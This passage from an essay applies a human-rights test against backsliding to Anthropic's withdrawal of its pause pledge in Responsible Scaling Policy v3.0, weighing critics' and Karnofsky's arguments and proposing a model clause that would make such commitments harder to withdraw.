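In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that withdrawing the pledge openly was better than quietly breaking it later, but he objects that people had relied on it. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, who recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still answer for breaking its promise. Karnofsky partly concedes this, writing that it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic was responsible for that.

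Williams and Freund assessed the change for GovAI, a research organisation, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. At first they disliked it, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They later viewed it more favourably because the new reports make the company more open, and because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They still worry that other companies will cite the change to weaken their own commitments without adopting the new reports.

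By July 2026 the retreat had spread beyond Anthropic. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. They called this "moving the goalposts". They also ranked Anthropic first for safety, with a C+.

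### Testing version 3.0

The table sets out how far the public record satisfies each condition that carries over.

| Condition | Public record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a step back? | Pledge to pause withdrawn; existing safeguards kept | Yes, in the text |
| Reasons and evidence | Detailed reasons; little evidence about competitors | Partly met |
| Necessity | A reasoned argument that outsiders can't check | Open |
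| Alternatives | Several, with reasons for rejecting them | Mostly met |
| End date | None | Failed |
| Floor | ASL-3 protections stay; no absolute limit for stronger models | Partly met |
| Independent review of the change | None before it took effect | Failed |

Anthropic's defenders could argue that the company did not step back, because it kept every safeguard already in use. In the Covenant's terms, the step back is normative (the commitment is weaker) but not, so far, empirical (protection in practice is not). Portugal's Constitutional Court rejected a similar argument in its 1984 ruling on the health service. Anthropic's case is somewhat better because its old pledge contained an exception, so people could legitimately expect a pause only if no rival behaved recklessly.

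Under that exception in version 2.2, Anthropic could lower its safeguards only if a rival had crossed, or was about to cross, a threshold without protection. Anthropic does not claim in the new policy or the announcement that any rival had done so. Under version 3.0, as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic may reach a dangerous threshold first. The company therefore has to explain why the exception was not enough.

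Karnofsky thought that using the exception would teach other developers that they could scrap commitments as soon as these became inconvenient, and that keeping it in reserve would have left staff working to two incompatible plans. These are serious reasons not to rely on the exception, but outsiders have only his account of the effects on staff.

The evidence is weakest on competition. Karnofsky is confident that some companies close to the frontier would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, but he chose not to name them. He also expects a pause to make Anthropic look alarmist and fail to persuade governments to act. Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real. But the strict test would also require Anthropic to show that continuing without the pledge is safer for the public than keeping it, after accounting for the risk that other companies copy the retreat,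 and nobody has published such a comparison.

However, Karnofsky also believes Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) are stronger than they would have been without something very like the old policy. He attributes this mainly to the company having publicly announced a goal, and only partly to the threat of a pause. If he is right, the Roadmap may work nearly as well, though he describes this as an open question.

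The requirement to consider alternatives is the one Anthropic meets best. The company considered defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it could easily meet them, but rejected this as contrary to the policy's purpose. Karnofsky explains why he did not favor waiting until the last possible moment, publishing the new reports while keeping the old pledge, or specifying in advance when a pause would be right. He mentions a private document about circumstances that would call for a pause, which he may turn into a public piece. A reviewer would want to read that document.

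Williams and Freund name two other options: a minimum level of staff or investment for the safety goals, and board approval before Anthropic releases any model above a certain capability. Under the approach suggested for states, Anthropic would have to respond to both.

The Covenant test also requires a government to consider the alternatives before it acts, and Greek judges rejected cuts made without a prior study. Karnofsky writes that he began pushing for the change in February 2025 and received many questions from people who saw private previews, so there was probably real deliberation. But both accounts of it appeared on the day the new policy took effect, too late for outsiders to influence the decision.

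The missing end date matters because Anthropic gave two kinds of reason for the change. Competition and political hostility to regulation may pass, so a change that depends on them should come up for review. Correcting a design flaw is a lasting change, more like raising the pension age because people live longer. The two conditional promises to delay would bring back part of the old pledge if circumstances changed, but only for highly capable models, and Anthropic would decide whether they had changed.

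Anthropic revised the policy four more times in the next five months, reaching *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) in July. According to Anthropic's page recording the revisions, version 3.1 made explicit that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, but that freedom gives outsiders nothing to rely on. Frequent revision also makes the choice of baseline important. Version 2.0 had already lengthened the interval between full risk assessments from three months to six, and version 2.2 had excluded theft by some insiders from the ASL-3 security standard. Anthropic gave reasons for both changes, but a reviewer who compared only the latest two versions would miss the combined effect of such changes.

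Only the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust had to consider the change before it took effect. In version 3.2 of the policy, Anthropic gave the Trust power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. This strengthens the checks on later decisions but does not cover changes to the policy. Karnofsky gives a fair reason for moving slowly on outside review, which is that many Anthropic employees share social circles with qualified reviewers and could become major donors to the reviewers' organisations.

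Version 3.0 would therefore fail the test as things stand. It clearly fails on time limits and review, and Anthropic could have met both requirements while making the same change. It is still unclear whether dropping the pledge was the safer choice, and with the burden of persuasion on Anthropic, that doubt would count against the company.

### Objections to the transfer

The Covenant protects people's rights against states that have ratified it, but nobody has a right to Anthropic's pledge. A company may legally publish a promise one year and withdraw it the next, so failing the test could not amount to a violation. A company can, however, agree to follow a procedure before it withdraws a promise. California already penalises companies that do not follow their own published frameworks, so a developer that wrote the procedure into its framework would have a legal reason to follow it.

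There is also no tribunal to review AI safety commitments. The UN Committee cannot annul laws, but states still answer its questions and sometimes act on its findings. Its slowness is a bigger concern, since Ireland's cuts had lasted seven years before the Committee examined them, and an AI model may be obsolete within one. Any reviewer of AI commitments would need to finish within weeks, and would have to start when the company announced a change, without waiting for a complaint.

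Karnofsky objects to the presumption itself. He wants people to judge changes on their merits, without "a strong presumption that the mere fact of changes is" good or bad. He thinks it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, but not to change any policy for any reason. Better evidence sometimes leads a developer to loosen a rule. In 2024 Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive online as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, after concluding that the level of ability it had first chosen did not warrant them.

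The test can accommodate such changes, because a company with good evidence can present it. Version 3.0 also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy's list of risks. Williams and Freund found no explanation, though they suggest that Anthropic may no longer expect these weapons to cause a catastrophe. If so, a page of evidence would probably satisfy a reviewer. Without it, nobody can judge the change on its merits, which is how Karnofsky wants changes to be judged. The burden of proof determines who must supply the evidence, and it affects the outcome only if the evidence is inconclusive.

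A more damaging objection is that companies will promise less if pledges are hard to withdraw. Karnofsky writes that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had known how people would regard later changes. A state cannot escape the retrogression rule by promising less, because the Covenant obliges it to keep making progress, but a company can call everything a goal rather than a commitment. That would be a loss, because an ambitious pledge seems to have led to better defences against jailbreaks.

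A modest promise people can trust may be worth more than a bold one that the company drops when it becomes expensive. The test should apply only to what a company presents as a firm commitment, so that companies can still set ambitious goals without having to defend every missed one. The test can make firm commitments harder to withdraw, but companies would still be free to make none. Only law can set a minimum, as the European code does by requiring frameworks to be state-of-the-art.

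Developers could also use competition as an excuse every time they weaken a commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and some competitor nearly always is moving quickly. If that were enough to justify weakening a commitment, the presumption against doing so would be worthless. A developer should therefore have to name the rival, describe its model and safeguards, and explain why matching its speed is safer than letting it go first. It should have to do so again after a fixed period, because the rival's lead may not last.

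Karnofsky points out that companies often know little about their rivals' unreleased models. If developers bear the burden of proof, some would therefore fail to prove a threat that was real. A reviewer could reduce this problem by accepting reasonable estimates and by asking the rivals for information in confidence.

### A model clause

A developer could adopt the test by adding a clause to its framework. The following seems close to the least that would work.

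1. This clause applies whenever the company removes or weakens a firm commitment that it made in any version of this framework in force during the past two years.
2. At least 30 days before the change takes effect, the company will publish a statement that identifies the commitment, lists the alternatives it considered, and gives its evidence that keeping the commitment would expose the public to a greater risk of severe harm than changing it.
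3. If the company relies on competition, it will name the competitors and give evidence about their models and safeguards. It may show confidential evidence to the reviewer alone.
4. An independent reviewer with full access to the evidence, and no financial interest in the company, will publish a finding before the change takes effect. If the evidence leaves a question of fact in doubt, the reviewer will decide it against the company.
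5. If the finding is against the company, the commitment stays in force unless the board votes to override the finding and publishes its reasons.
6. A change that relies on competition lapses after 12 months unless the company justifies it again with new evidence.
7. The company will not rely on competition to remove safeguards it already uses against help with weapons capable of mass casualties.
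8. The company may change this clause only by following it.

Paragraph 5 is weaker than a veto, which few companies would accept. The board can still do what it wants, but only openly and against a published finding. Paragraph 7 requires less than the Covenant's minimum core, since it protects only what already exists. Anthropic has in effect accepted this requirement by promising to maintain its ASL-3 protections. Without paragraph 8, a company could delete the clause first and then the commitment.

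The clause also has to be in the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic uses to meet its legal duties. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, a separate document, as voluntary. If the clause appeared only in that policy, California's Attorney General might have no grounds to act when the company ignored it. For the same reason, it is unclear whether the February rewrite triggered California's requirement to publish a justification.

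Under this clause, Anthropic would have had to publish its case for version 3.0 by 25 January 2026. It would also have had to choose which reason to rely on. If it relied on competition, it would have had to give a reviewer the names that Karnofsky left out, and the change would lapse in February 2027 unless the company justified it again. If it relied on the design flaws, the change could be permanent, but Anthropic would have had to show that the old pledge was making the public less safe even without pressure from rivals.
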